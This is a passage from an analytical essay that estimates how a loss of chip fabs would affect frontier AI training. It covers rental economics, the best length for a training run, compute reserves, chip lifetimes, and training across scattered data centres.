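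If earnings per chip triple, the cost and the gain both triple, and the laboratory still breaks even. But if the laboratory's stock of chips had quadrupled by the time the model was ready, as OpenAI's did in a year, the same improvement would have applied to four times as many chips. The run would then have earned almost three times its cost, even if earnings per chip had fallen by a factor of 1.4 as chips became cheaper. A fab closure therefore makes training less attractive mainly by stopping this growth. High rents are also a problem for a laboratory that rents its chips, because it has to pay before the model earns anything.

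Competition, however, gives a laboratory a stronger reason to keep training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. A laboratory that expects to lose its customers if it stops training has much more at stake than a 20 percent improvement. But its rivals would also be short of chips. Each laboratory would need only to keep up with the others, so all of them could slow down without losing customers.

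### Training for longer

A run twice as long uses twice the compute on the same chips. Laboratories normally avoid very long runs because, by the time the model is finished, a rival that started later has better algorithms and more chips. Suppose a run can use only the chips and algorithms available when it starts, and the laboratory wants the best possible model on a given date. The best length, in years, is then

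*T* = 1 ÷ ln(yearly growth of compute × yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The best length for a training run is about five months if a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve threefold. It rises to about ten months if compute grows only 1.1-fold a year, with the same algorithmic progress. The threefold rate is an assumption, and a shortage of chips for experiments might lower it, which would favour even longer runs.

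However, the extra compute does little to keep the frontier on trend. The longer run doubles the compute but finishes five months later, and on trend, frontier runs would have grown 1.9-fold in that time. The laboratory also uses its chips for longer on each run, so it trains fewer models.

### How long the frontier could stay on trend

One view is that laboratories with enough money could keep scaling up frontier training runs for another year or two. An Epoch AI essay on lead times provides some support for this. Epoch AI expects the growth of laboratories' total compute to slow, but says that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if laboratories put a larger fraction of their compute into them. When the essay was written, OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the fraction would have to rise about 2.3-fold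 in one year, or 5.2-fold in two.

The essay does not cover a loss of fabs. After a closure, the same reserve would run out sooner because the laboratory's total compute would hardly grow. The next table combines this reserve with the gains from the single-buyer example and shows how many months of normal growth (4.5-fold a year) each combination could replace.

| Laboratory's total compute | Main run's fraction unchanged | Fraction rises 2.3-fold | Fraction rises 5.2-fold |
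|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Buys a fifth of new chips (1.1-fold) | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Buys all new chips (1.5-fold) | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Buys all new chips and absorbs two rivals (3.5-fold) | 10 | 17 | 23 |

The last column is hard to believe. If the main run uses a tenth of a laboratory's compute, a 5.2-fold increase takes it to 52 percent, slightly more than the share OpenAI spent on all research and development in 2025. The laboratory would have to give up nearly all its experiments or most of its customers. If the run already uses a fifth, the same increase would require more compute than the laboratory has. A 2.3-fold increase, from a tenth to 23 percent, would mean cutting everything else by about 14 percent, which a determined laboratory could do.

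A determined developer with enough money could therefore keep the largest training run on trend for roughly seven to ten months, or almost a year and a half if it could absorb two large rivals. These are upper estimates because they assume that everything happens at once.

The opposing view is that this only concentrates a stock that has almost stopped growing. In the example, the laboratory's compute rises from 0.2 to 0.7 while everyone else's falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the world's total grows by only a tenth. The next year, the laboratory can buy at most another 0.1, which raises its total by 14 percent, and the year after that by 12.5 percent. Nor can it keep increasing the fraction of its compute that goes to its main run for long, and doing so takes chips from the experiments that produce better algorithms.

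Losing fabs acts like a price rise for the largest training run and like a limit on quantity for the world's total compute. The largest run could keep growing for some months after total compute had nearly stopped growing. Forecasters who judge progress by the largest run would see little change at first and then a sudden slowdown, while those who judge it by all the compute used for research would see the slowdown in the first year. A model of AI progress should therefore track the largest run and total research compute separately.

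### How long the chips last

Whether the stock stays level would depend on how long chips last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts for several years, though the exact figure is disputed. The database ignores retirements, which is reasonable while the stock grows so fast that old chips make up little of it. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to provide less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction. After a closure, old chips would remain a significant part of the stock, so retirements would matter.

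Because most of the stock is young, retirements would come late and close together. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years, the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year before the closure, and 0.1 is added each year afterwards. The stock then rises from 1 to 1.15 after three years, but falls to 1.02 after four and 0.5 after five, when the last chips from before the closure stop working. If chips last seven years, the drop comes two years later, when new fabs might be open. Real failures would be more spread out, and heavier use might make chips fail sooner.

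These differences have hardly any effect in the first year or two, but they matter a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to buy a rival mainly for its hardware, because much of that hardware might fail before it could be replaced.

### Whether scattered chips can train one model

Renting and merging bring their full gains only if chips in many places can train one model together. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, and connections between distant sites are slower than those inside a building. Laboratories have relied heavily on larger sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But each site still holds only a small part of the world's chips. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, one of the largest, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which was two-fifths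 of Anthropic's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

If one run had to fit on one site, the options would rank differently. Merging with a rival would add sites without making any of them larger, whereas the year's new chips could all go to the same place. A tenth of the running stock at the end of 2025 was 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the number at the Indiana campus. A site with that much computing power would need about 1.3 gigawatts for its computers alone, based on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Building a data centre of that size takes one to three years, according to Epoch AI's essay on lead times, so the laboratory would need one already under construction.

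The mix of chips is another difficulty. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, whereas Amazon's Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different chips across several clouds, but Forlini describes it as sending separate jobs to suitable hardware, which is easier than running one job across all of it. Experiments and user requests can run almost anywhere, so a merged laboratory could at least move them to the scattered chips and keep its largest site for the main run.
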